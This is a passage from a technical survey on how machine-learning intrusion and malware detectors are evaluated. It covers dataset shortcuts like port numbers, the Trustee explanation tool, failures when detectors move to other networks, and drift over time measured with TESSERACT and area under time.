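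There is also more than one corrected version of the dataset. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists repairs by different groups, including one that rewrote CICFlowMeter and released the result as LYCOS-IDS2017. Even studies that use the same release treat failed attacks differently. Campos left them out, while *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* relabelled them as benign, as the dataset's authors recommend, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

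### Destination port as a shortcut

A classifier can also score well on attacks it has not trained on by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has little to do with the real task. Campos suspected one in CIC-IDS2018, where models detected cross-site scripting surprisingly often. The evidence of that attack is in the text of a web request, which flow records do not contain. The models may have picked up on the timing or size of the simulated traffic instead.

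The destination port is a better-documented example. This number identifies the service a connection is for, such as 22 for SSH or 80 for unencrypted web pages. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained a small random forest on this number alone. When tested on equal numbers of attack and benign flows, it was 91.8 percent accurate on CIC-IDS2017 and 89.7 percent on CIC-IDS2018. For the password-guessing attacks in CIC-IDS2017, accuracy was 99.6 percent.

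Port numbers work so well because the simulated users visited only a few services. Port scans touched thousands of ports that no simulated user contacted, and password guessing targeted services they seldom used. Port numbers were much less useful where attacks and users shared a port. In an older dataset, almost all of one set of attacks went to port 80, as did much of the ordinary browsing, and accuracy was only 57.9 percent.

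Some attacks do target particular services, which is a reason to keep the feature. D'hooge and colleagues grant that this argument has some merit in theory, but argue that the datasets do not contain enough ordinary traffic to the same services. The feature carries no information if a dataset has the same proportion of attacks on every port, and otherwise it reflects choices made in the laboratory. They recommend leaving it out and list many published detectors that used it or similar information.

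The port alone would make a very poor detector. In the CIC-IDS2017 test, it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the benign flows left over after balancing. But a larger model may combine the port with other features and appear more accurate than it is. The port, the addresses and the time of recording are easy to remove, but other shortcuts are harder to spot.

### Reading a black-box model with Trustee

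Trustee is a program for finding such shortcuts, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed and tried on published models. It approximates a trained model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that an expert can read. The tree learns to copy the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. Its fidelity is the F1 score of the tree's answers measured against the model's. For a classifier, the procedure is:

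1. Run the model on its training data and record its answers.
2. Take a random sample, for example 30 percent of the data, and train a tree on part of it to predict the recorded answers.
3. Find the remaining examples in the sample on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees pay more attention to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
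5. Cut this tree down to the few branches that handle the most inputs, for example ten.
6. Repeat the whole process, for example ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

An expert then checks whether the questions in the tree make sense. If one feature dominates, the expert can remove it and retrain the model. A score that hardly changes suggests that the data contain other shortcuts. The most convincing check is to create realistic inputs on which the shortcut fails.

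A neural network used the first 784 bytes of each recorded session to decide whether the traffic came from a virtual private network (VPN), with reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 percent. A decision tree with only three splits reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. The network had learned to distinguish two file layouts. All the recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information at the start of each packet, but about 90 percent of the VPN recordings did not. As a result, the 49th byte was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the other recordings.

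Jacobs and colleagues then altered the three bytes that the tree used, and the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The network evidently also relied on shortcuts that the tree left out, even though the tree had perfect fidelity. Average recall fell to 0.555, close to guessing, only when the team scrambled the first 128 bytes.

Heartbleed is a software flaw that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory. CIC-IDS2017 contains 11 flows of this attack, and a random forest identified the ones in its test set perfectly. The decision tree used to explain the forest separated them by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. With that feature removed, the timing of the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attack tool had kept its connections open. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked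 data. The forest missed all of them. The packets were still about as large, so the tree's rule should have caught them, which again suggests that the tree only partly explained the forest.

nPrintML treats each bit of the packet headers as a feature, which gives 4,480 features per flow. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. The tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router reduces by one. In the dataset, attacks came from outside the network and benign traffic from inside, and most attacks came from a single Linux machine, so the counter's value distinguished attacks from benign traffic. Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and other important features and retrained the system several times. It still scored 0.990 with only the bits of one optional header field left.

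On about 4,000 flows from a university network, labelled by the rule-based detector Suricata, nPrintML had an average F1 score of 0.282 and found none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had learned to recognise port scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had one. Suricata's labels are not perfect, and its rules may define an attack differently from the training data, but labelling errors are unlikely to account for a recall of zero on denial-of-service flows.

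Trustee can show that a model uses shortcuts, but not that it uses none. Separate runs can produce different trees, so the procedure includes the final comparison. In one experiment without that step, some trees agreed with the others on only about 80 percent of inputs.

### How common these problems are

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) summarise their 2022 study, which checked 30 papers from the previous decade at four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. In 90 percent, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73 percent, training used information that would not be available in practice. These figures include papers in which the problem was only partial. The researchers contacted the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at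 least one of the problems. Average agreement on individual findings was 63 percent.

Classifiers can learn shortcuts from Android apps as well as from network traffic. Researchers who build datasets of Android apps often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mainly from Chinese stores. On data mixed this way, Drebin, a well-known malware classifier, treated the web address of Google's store as one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When Arp and colleagues took both kinds of app from Google's store, Drebin's recall fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent, while its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

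Arp and colleagues also retested Kitsune, an intrusion detector that combines several neural networks and uses 115 features. The test recording contained an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other household devices. They compared Kitsune with a rule that counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusually high or low counts. The rule had a similar AUROC and performed better at low false-positive rates. Jacobs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using Trustee. When they spread the attack packets out over time, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to the level of benign traffic.

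In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial that was not peer reviewed, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues considered nine models from eight papers whose results they could reproduce, including the four above. They judged none of the models credible. By their definition, a credible model works in new settings and makes decisions in a way people understand. In every case, they traced the problem to how researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. They want reviewers to reject papers that report only a high score on data like the training data.

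The editorial is an opinion piece based on the group's own work with Trustee, and its authors include the tool's developers. They describe their search for papers as informal. All nine models had F1 scores close to 1, where one would most expect shortcuts. The result is good evidence that a near-perfect score deserves suspicion, but not that every published detector has the same fault.

### Whether cleaner data would be enough

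Researchers can make comparisons between classifiers much fairer by holding out whole campaigns, correcting the labels and removing the port numbers. Campos's score of 0.949 suggests that good detectors would still do well after these changes. But the changes cannot remove a shortcut that every campaign in a dataset shares. All the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from outside the network, so a model that relies on the time-to-live counter could recognise a held-out attack without having learned anything about attacks.

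Holding out campaigns also requires several campaigns of each attack type. Five of the eight attack classes in Campos's version of CIC-IDS2017 have only one. If that campaign is held out of training, the model can at best detect it by its resemblance to other types of attack. Repeating an attack with the same settings would not help much. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) recommends varying each attack's settings and timing, along with the victim's configuration and defences. It also recommends that dataset creators measure the victim's performance during an attack, because most denial-of-service attacks in the public datasets have little effect on a properly configured web server.

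Even when the labels are correct, the harmless traffic can be unrealistic. CIC-IDS2017 simulates 25 users and a few protocols, and Catillo and colleagues cite work in which a single-feature classifier does fairly well on many academic datasets. The flow records also differ from those an operator would have. Standard monitoring tools split a long connection into several records after a fixed time. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the repaired version of CICFlowMeter does not split connections this way. A long download would therefore have different durations and byte counts in CICFlowMeter's records than in an operator's.

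Even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same on a working network, the performance behind the 0.949 score would not be good enough. The precision, recall and class sizes that Campos reports imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3 percent. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, only about 3 percent of alerts would be correct.

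## Testing a detector on a network it was not trained on

Holding out whole attack campaigns tests a detector on new attacks, but the harmless traffic in the test still comes from the same network as the training data. A company that buys a detector usually runs it on a network whose traffic the developer has never recorded. Researchers imitate this by training a classifier on data from one network and testing it on data from another, without retraining.

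### The procedure

1. Convert the raw traffic from both networks into the same features with the same software.
2. Map both sets of labels to shared classes. Datasets seldom have the same attack categories, so this usually leaves only "attack" and "benign".
3. Train on part of A and test on held-out campaigns from A. This gives a home score for the same features.
4. Choose the alert threshold from A's data alone.
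5. Run the classifier on B without changing the model, the scaling of the features or the threshold, and record recall and the false-positive rate.
6. Repeat for every pair of networks in both directions, and publish the full matrix of results.

Keeping the threshold from A shows how the detector would perform on the day it is installed. Reporting AUROC on B as well shows whether a new threshold could help. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports a model whose F1 score fell from 0.965 on CIC-IDS2017 to 0.606 on CIC-IDS2018. Its AUROC on the second dataset was 0.530, which means it ranked attacks above benign flows only slightly more often than chance, and no threshold would have made it work well.

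Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, published a full matrix for four datasets, all in NetFlow, a common format for flow records, with the same 43 features. Two of the datasets, BoT-IoT and TON_IoT, simulate networks of connected devices such as sensors and cameras. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for Extra Tree, a classifier built from randomised decision trees. The last row gives the score for flagging every flow, calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset.

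| Trained on | Tested on BoT-IoT | Tested on CIC-IDS2018 | Tested on TON_IoT | Tested on UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.8 | 22.3 | 85.5 | 4.9 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 0.1 | 84.6 | 62.3 | 0.6 |
| TON_IoT | 24.4 | 44.8 | 77.6 | 0.0 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 94.8 | 17.5 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| Flagging every flow | 99.8 | 21.3 | 78.0 | 7.7 |

The F1 scores of four supervised models fell by an average of 56 points when the test data came from a different dataset than the training data. Layeghy and Portmann also stress that the results depend on which dataset is used for training. Extra Tree scored 94.8 percent when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9 percent when the datasets were swapped.

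Much of that asymmetry probably comes from the metric. Attacks make up 99.6 percent of BoT-IoT and 4 percent of this version of UNSW-NB15, so a detector that flags everything gets a very high F1 score on the first and a very low one on the second. Only three of the 12 transfers in the table beat that detector, and training and testing on BoT-IoT does not beat it either. Recall and the false-positive rate would have been easier to interpret.

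Layeghy and Portmann also tested three models that train only on benign traffic and flag departures from it. Their F1 scores fell by an average of 28 points, which the researchers took to mean that such models generalise better. However, these scores had less room to fall, since they were only 55 to 88 percent on the networks the models were trained on. The researchers also used balanced test data, where flagging everything gives an F1 score of 67 percent. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing the Foundations*, summarise an earlier test of four models that also learn without attack labels. When they moved the models between CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, accuracy fell by about 26 percent on average and AUROC by about 30 percent, leaving the models only slightly better than random guessing.

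### What differs between networks

A network with different devices and applications has a different mix of protocols, which is covariate shift. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) reports a classifier's F1 scores on variations of one simulated network. The score was 0.82 with more realistic delays between actions and 0.83 with a larger dataset, both within about 7 percent of the original score. It fell to 0.27 when DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) dominated.

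The layout of a network can change what a feature means. A time-to-live value that marks the attacker's machine on one network may belong to an ordinary office computer on another, which is concept shift for a model that uses this value. Differences in normal behaviour, such as whether a company runs backups at night, have the same effect.

Attackers' tools and targets also vary, which changes the distribution of inputs within the attack class. If the share of attacks changes, there is label shift too.

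In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) separated the effect of new attacks from that of new benign traffic by keeping the home network's benign flows and adding attacks from other networks. The false-positive rate therefore stayed the same, but the detectors missed most of the attacks. Among the exceptions, a detector trained on TON_IoT data had an F1 score of 82 percent on botnet attacks from other networks, although its training data contained none. (A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control.) A weakness of this design is that the imported attacks also carry traces of the network they came from, and a detector may react to those.

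A detector can miss new types of attack even on the network it was trained on. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that three detectors for industrial systems scored well on standard metrics but largely failed to detect attack types missing from their training data.

### Industrial networks and TON_IoT

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested detectors small enough to run on factory equipment. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed recording with 14 types of attack. They tested these models on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. To make the datasets compatible, they reduced each record to 16 features describing the protocol, four TCP flags and the range each port number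 fell into.

| F1 score | Edge-IIoTset (home) | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.192 | 0.136 |

No model did better on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 than flagging every flow as an attack. The decision tree had a recall of 97.6 percent there, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 99 percent of benign flows. The recurrent network did best on Gotham. It caught 61 percent of attacks there and flagged about 34 percent of benign traffic, so some of what it had learned transferred, but far too little to be useful.

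Hakim and colleagues grouped the port numbers into ranges to prevent models from using ports as a shortcut, but the models used the ranges instead. The decision tree's most important feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5 percent of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42 percent in Gotham and 0.09 percent in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

The paper also reports that WUSTL-IIoT-2021 looked easier than Gotham on balanced samples and harder on samples with a natural share of attacks. But the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 37 percent of the "balanced" samples for WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and 10 percent for Gotham. The reversal therefore mostly reflects how F1 rises with the share of attacks, and gives little evidence about balanced testing.

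Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three models on one dataset and tested them on another, using UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT in both directions. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset was 95.1 percent accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8 percent on TON_IoT. Its accuracy was 38.1 percent when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 39.5 percent in the other direction.

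These results are worse than guessing, because the published scores imply that the random forest flagged benign flows more often than attacks. On TON_IoT it flagged 38 percent of attacks and about 62 percent of benign flows, and on UNSW-NB15 it flagged 53 percent of attacks and about 84 percent of benign flows. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, had an accuracy of 77.8 percent on TON_IoT, but about 77.9 percent of that test set were attacks, so flagging everything would have done as well.

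### Malware files from other collections

Detectors that examine program files do not depend on a network's layout, and the public collections of these files have a standard set of features. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two collections of Windows programs, EMBER and BODMAS, and tested them on four others. The model that did best on programs from the training collections used LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost.

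| Test files | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out EMBER and BODMAS | 0.998 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM (threats found in operation, 2022) | 0.998 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO (security testers' attack tools) | 0.977 | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M (large general collection) | 0.949 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS (deliberately disguised programs) | 0.550 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

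Transfer worked well for TRITIUM and fairly well for INFERNO, so a change of dataset does not always make a detector fail. The failures are hard to attribute to the age of the files, because TRITIUM is newer than the training data and SOREL-20M overlaps with it in time. The failure on ERMDS is easier to explain, since its creators altered the programs to hide their contents.

The results may still overstate how well the detector would perform in deployment. Measuring recall at a false positive rate of exactly 1 percent normally means choosing a new threshold on each test set, which requires labels that a new customer would not have.

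### Whether mismatched data explain the failures

These tests may mostly measure differences in how researchers prepared the data. In the industrial study, Edge-IIoTset and Gotham describe packets, while WUSTL-IIoT-2021 describes flows and has no TCP flags, so the researchers filled in zeros. Hossain and colleagues used all available features when testing on the same network they trained on, but only the seven shared features when testing on a different one, so the missing features may explain some of the drop in performance. Labels also matter, since Campos obtained a far higher score with corrected data on the same network.

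Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, removed several of these differences. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018 whose flows had been rebuilt from the original recordings with identical features, drew equal numbers of attack and benign flows from each, and left out port numbers. XGBoost still failed on the network it was not trained on. Without the time-to-live features, its F1 score was 0.997 on the training network and 0.049 on the other, where it missed 97 percent of attacks.

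Removing four packet-length features as well lowered the transfer score slightly, to 0.028. Removing three more features, which describe TCP flags and window sizes, raised it to 0.812, while the home score barely changed. This suggests that much of the failure came from features that reflected the laboratory's equipment, though Atif and Ali could not cleanly separate these traces from real signs of attack. They chose the final feature set by its score on the target network, so the score would probably be lower on a third network. The detector that scored 0.812 also had a false-positive rate of about 27 percent.

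Mismatched features therefore cannot explain all the failures. The malware results support this, since all the malware collections had the same features. But the attack categories in UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018 are almost entirely different, so Atif and Ali's test still combines a new network with new attacks. Both networks were also testbeds, and a detector that learned the quirks of one testbed might fail on another for reasons that would not apply to a detector trained on several working networks.

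A fair test would therefore do more than match the features. It would:

- give every category, such as a protocol, the same numerical code in both datasets
- use the same definition of an attack, including whether failed attempts count
- run the same attacks on both networks, and then add new ones as a separate test
- report the home score for the reduced set of features
- include the score for flagging everything
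- keep one network completely out of the choice of features and settings

### Whether benchmarks still rank detectors correctly

A benchmark could still be useful if scores fell on new data but the best model remained the best. There is strong evidence from image classification that model rankings can hold in this way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across many models and several kinds of shift. The relation was weaker in some cases, including tissue images from different hospitals.

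*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that deliberately choosing difficult backgrounds lowered image classifiers' accuracy. Some classifiers changed rank, but their ranks on a new set of images still correlated at 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

In many security studies, detectors rank differently on a new network than on the one they were trained on. Campos found that XGBoost did best on CIC-IDS2017, but a random forest did best when the detectors were moved to CIC-IDS2018. In Atif and Ali's study, XGBoost tied with RoBERTa, a language model trained to read flow records as text, on the training network. On the other network, XGBoost led by 25 points of balanced accuracy, and RoBERTa flagged 78 percent of benign flows. In a separate test with attacks altered to avoid detection, RoBERTa's F1 was about 17 points higher than XGBoost's.

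Among the malware detectors, LightGBM performed best on data from the source it was trained on. On SOREL-20M, however, Extra Trees, a forest of randomised trees, detected 54.6 percent of the malware at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with LightGBM's 35.5 percent. The ranking can also depend on the metric. On INFERNO, a random forest had a higher F1 score than LightGBM, 94.5 against 92.3 percent, but at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate it detected only 46.4 percent of the malware, compared with LightGBM's 81.9 percent.

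Some apparent reversals are less convincing. In the industrial study, the decision tree ranked last on Gotham and first on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, but it came first by flagging nearly everything. *Expectations Versus Reality* (Hesford, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared four detectors on five datasets and concluded that the best choice depends on the dataset. Its overall winner, a neural network, had perfect recall and identical accuracy and precision on every dataset, which is only possible if it flagged every input. The test data also seem to have differed between detectors. The scores for UNSW-NB15 imply that attacks made up 98 percent of the neural network's test set and at most 13 percent of another detector's.

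One reason for the contrast with image classification is that intrusion detectors often have almost identical scores on the network they were trained on. In the industrial study, the decision tree and the feed-forward network disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test records from the training network. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the tree flagged 97.6 percent of attacks and the feed-forward network 74.3 percent. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the first test, because the two models had learned different rules that fitted the training network equally well. The image studies compared models with a much wider range of scores, and Recht and colleagues deliberately kept the new data similar to the old.

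A large gap between detectors on a sound security benchmark may therefore still indicate which will do better on another network, but a gap of a few thousandths probably does not. The security studies each compare only a few types of model, so they show that rankings can change but not how often. A stronger test would use dozens of detectors with widely different home scores and measure the rank correlation between those scores and their scores on several other networks.

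### What data from the new network can recover

Hakim and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of labelled data from Gotham would restore their detectors' performance. They set aside half of a Gotham sample for evaluation and used increasing fractions of the other half for training. With 2,961 labelled records, the recurrent network's F1 score rose to 0.585, but with 14,805 it fell to 0.429. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 records, when its score rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network's score rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network never improved.

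The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers retrained the tree on both the old and new data but updated the neural networks on the new data alone. The evaluation records also came from the same recordings as the new training data, so near-copies of the same attacks may have made recovery look easier than it was.

Labelling would also take much more work on a live network. About 10 percent of the Gotham sample were attacks, so 2,961 records contained roughly 300. Where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, an operator would have to label about 3 million randomly chosen flows to find 300. Staging known attacks on the network would be quicker, but would add only attacks the operator had thought of.

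Adding training data from one source can make a detector worse on data from another. When Vieira and colleagues added the disguised programs from ERMDS to the training data, LightGBM's recall on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5 to 6.0 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Its score on test data from the original training source hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the drop.

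Unlabelled traffic is much easier to collect than labelled traffic. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it after installation to build a new profile of normal behaviour for each service, such as a search engine. The method relies on the observation that different people's visits to the same service produce similar sequences of packet sizes, even when the contents differ. The software groups similar visits, treats the largest groups as normal and flags visits that fall outside them. It updates these groups as traffic changes, without retraining the underlying model.

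In the paper's tests, the system's F1 fell by at most 0.12 points when it moved between networks, compared with an average of 55 points for earlier detectors. Part of this advantage comes from using the new network's traffic, which a detector with a fixed profile does not do. The method assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, since otherwise the largest group of similar visits could be the attack.

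## How accuracy falls as data change over time

Even on a single network, a detector encounters data that differ from its training data, because software, traffic and attacks change. Google adds functions to Android, and app developers start using them. Companies move to new cloud services, which changes the flows on their networks. Malware authors rewrite their programs, partly to escape detection. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for instance, obscures its manifest, the file that lists an app's components and requested permissions. Many detectors use that file as evidence.

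Few kinds of malware last long. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) sorted Android malware collected over 12 years into 1,380 families, or groups of programs that behave alike. Only ten families appeared in every year up to 2024.

### Why cross-validation lets a classifier learn from the future

Shuffling a dataset splits malware families between training and test sets, just as it splits attack campaigns. In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher tests a model on each tenth of the shuffled data after training it on the rest. If a family with 100 variants first appeared in June 2016, each model trains on about 90 of them, whereas a detector already in use when the family appeared would have trained on none.

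*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the scores of Android malware classifiers and proposed rules for a fairer test. An extended study, also called *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), repeated the work on 259,230 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10 percent of them malicious. It tested two classifiers. Drebin extracts features such as permissions and function calls without running the app, and adds up a learned weight for each. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network.

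Under ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, Drebin scored 0.47 and DeepDrebin 0.36.

Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones, which implies a recall of about 36 percent and a false-positive rate just under 2 percent. DeepDrebin's F1 score of 0.36 may be too low, because the error counts that Kan and colleagues publish for it elsewhere in the study imply a score of about 0.45. The two classifiers therefore probably aged about equally badly.

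### Three constraints on a fair test

TESSERACT is also the name of the software that applies the rules. It imposes three constraints:

1. Every training sample is older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless samples come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in the wild.

The table gives the F1 scores that Kan and colleagues obtained when they followed or violated these constraints. Except where noted, 10 percent of the apps in both the training and test sets were malicious.

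| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints kept | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 90% malware in the test set | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 90% malware in both sets | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Cross-validation with 90% malware in both sets | 0.98 | 0.98 |

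Scores rose in both experiments that broke the rule on the order of training and test data. Cross-validation had the larger effect, but testing on a mixture of older and newer apps also raised the score, because a model trained on one variant of an old malware family will usually recognise the others. A vendor may have good reason to check that a new model still catches old malware, but that check needs a separate test with its own score.

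The rule on matching dates prevents a classifier from using differences in the apps' dates as a shortcut. If all the malware predates a new Android function and the harmless apps do not, a classifier can separate the two by looking for that function. In the original study, mismatched dates inflated the scores. Drebin scored 0.77 with mismatched dates and 0.58 with matched ones, and MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by the order in which they call functions, scored 0.65 and 0.32. In the extended study, however, mismatched dates lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30 and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged. Mismatched dates therefore make a score unreliable but not always too high, since a shortcut based on dates can also mislead the classifier if the test apps do not follow the same pattern.

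Researchers still find this rule hard to follow. *LFreeDA* (2025) tests a Windows malware detector on each new month of malware, but the harmless programs in its test are undated and come from fresh installations of Windows and common applications. The study assumes that harmless software stays about the same, so its test can measure how well the detector detects new malware, but not whether new harmless software would cause more false alarms.

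An unrealistically high share of malware in a test set inflates F1 by raising precision, as Bayes' rule predicts. Kan and colleagues removed harmless apps at random until malware made up 90 percent of the test set. The F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.84 in the table are below the 0.95 that flagging every app in such a test set would give.

Estimates of the true share of malware among Android apps range from 6 percent, according to one security company, to 16 percent in AndroZoo, the public archive that supplied the study's apps. The study uses 10 percent as a compromise. At 6 percent, Drebin's precision over the four test years would fall from about 70 to about 56 percent. Only the test set needs a realistic share of malware, since developers may choose whatever mixture trains the best model.

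### Area under time

A single F1 score for four years of apps says nothing about when the errors occurred. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and summarise the curve by its area under time, or AUT. If M(k) is the score in period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT(M, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [M(k) + M(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Each term is the average of two neighbouring months' scores, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. For monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the three averages are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, so the AUT is 1.95/3 = 0.65.

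A detector that scored 0.75 for three months and then fell to 0.15 would also have an AUT of 0.65, as would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.8. An operator would want to replace the first detector at once and keep the second.

Over the 48 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Yearly figures show that the near-tie hides some differences:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
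| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network did better in the second year and worse in the others. The original study, which ended in 2016, had concluded that deep learning aged better, but Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after adding two more years of data. Drebin's AUT also fell from 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 0.14 in the fourth, a drop that the yearly averages don't show.

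Drebin averaged 0.75 in its first three months, 0.10 below its cross-validation score. That average would matter most to an operator who retrains every quarter, while one who cannot update a device for years needs the scores from later months. Area under time (AUT) values from tests of different lengths are not comparable, because a longer test usually includes worse months.

AUT also gives a month with a handful of samples the same weight as a month with thousands. In an example from *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a detector has an F1 of 0 on a period with two samples and 0.8 on one with 100, so its AUT is 0.4. The paper proposes weighting each period's F1 by its number of samples, which gives 0.78.

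Weighting periods by sample count also has a drawback, because the count often depends on the collector. In the test data, 43 percent of the dated files come from the last of ten periods, January to April 2022, so the weighted score is largely a score for those four months. Publishing the curve with the number of samples in each period avoids having to choose whether to weight.

### Windows programs and PDF files

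Kan and colleagues found weaker drift outside Android. They trained boosted decision trees on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017, using the EMBER collection, and tested them on the next 21 months. The AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months. EMBER has a larger share of malware, which raises F1, but the same share would add only a few hundredths to Drebin's score. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97.

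The researchers suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that PDF is a stable format. Both explanations are plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. The PDF test lasted only ten weeks, and *ADAPT* (2025), which also uses a ten-week PDF dataset, attributes the weak drift in its data to the short period. The Windows test counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, whereas four were enough for Android, so the Windows malware may have been easier to recognise. F1 on the Windows test did drop in January 2018, but partly because EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data.

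Later work supports the view that Windows detectors remain accurate for a few months. *EMBER2024* (2025) tested its classifiers on files that first appeared between one and 12 weeks after the newest training file. They still detected malware accurately, including the Android classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.987. However, a high AUROC does not rule out a drop in recall at an operator's existing threshold.

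Over several years, Windows malware detectors lose much more accuracy. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on files dated 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best was again a boosted decision tree model using expert-designed features. Its F1 was 0.99 on a random split of the older data, but its weighted average F1 on the later files was 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, also scored 0.99 on the random split, so that test was little help in predicting which of the two would do better on later files. MalConv scored only 0.52 on those files, where 20 of the other 29 detectors did better.

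The leading detectors' scores rose and fell between periods instead of declining steadily. The later files also came from a different collection, so the drop in scores combines the effects of time and a change of source.

### Network traffic ten years apart

Most public network datasets cover days or weeks, so they cannot show drift over years. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) provides a dataset that spans ten years, with about three million flows each from January 2011, 2016 and 2021. The flows come from recordings of a link between Japan and the United States, made for 15 minutes a day since 2007.

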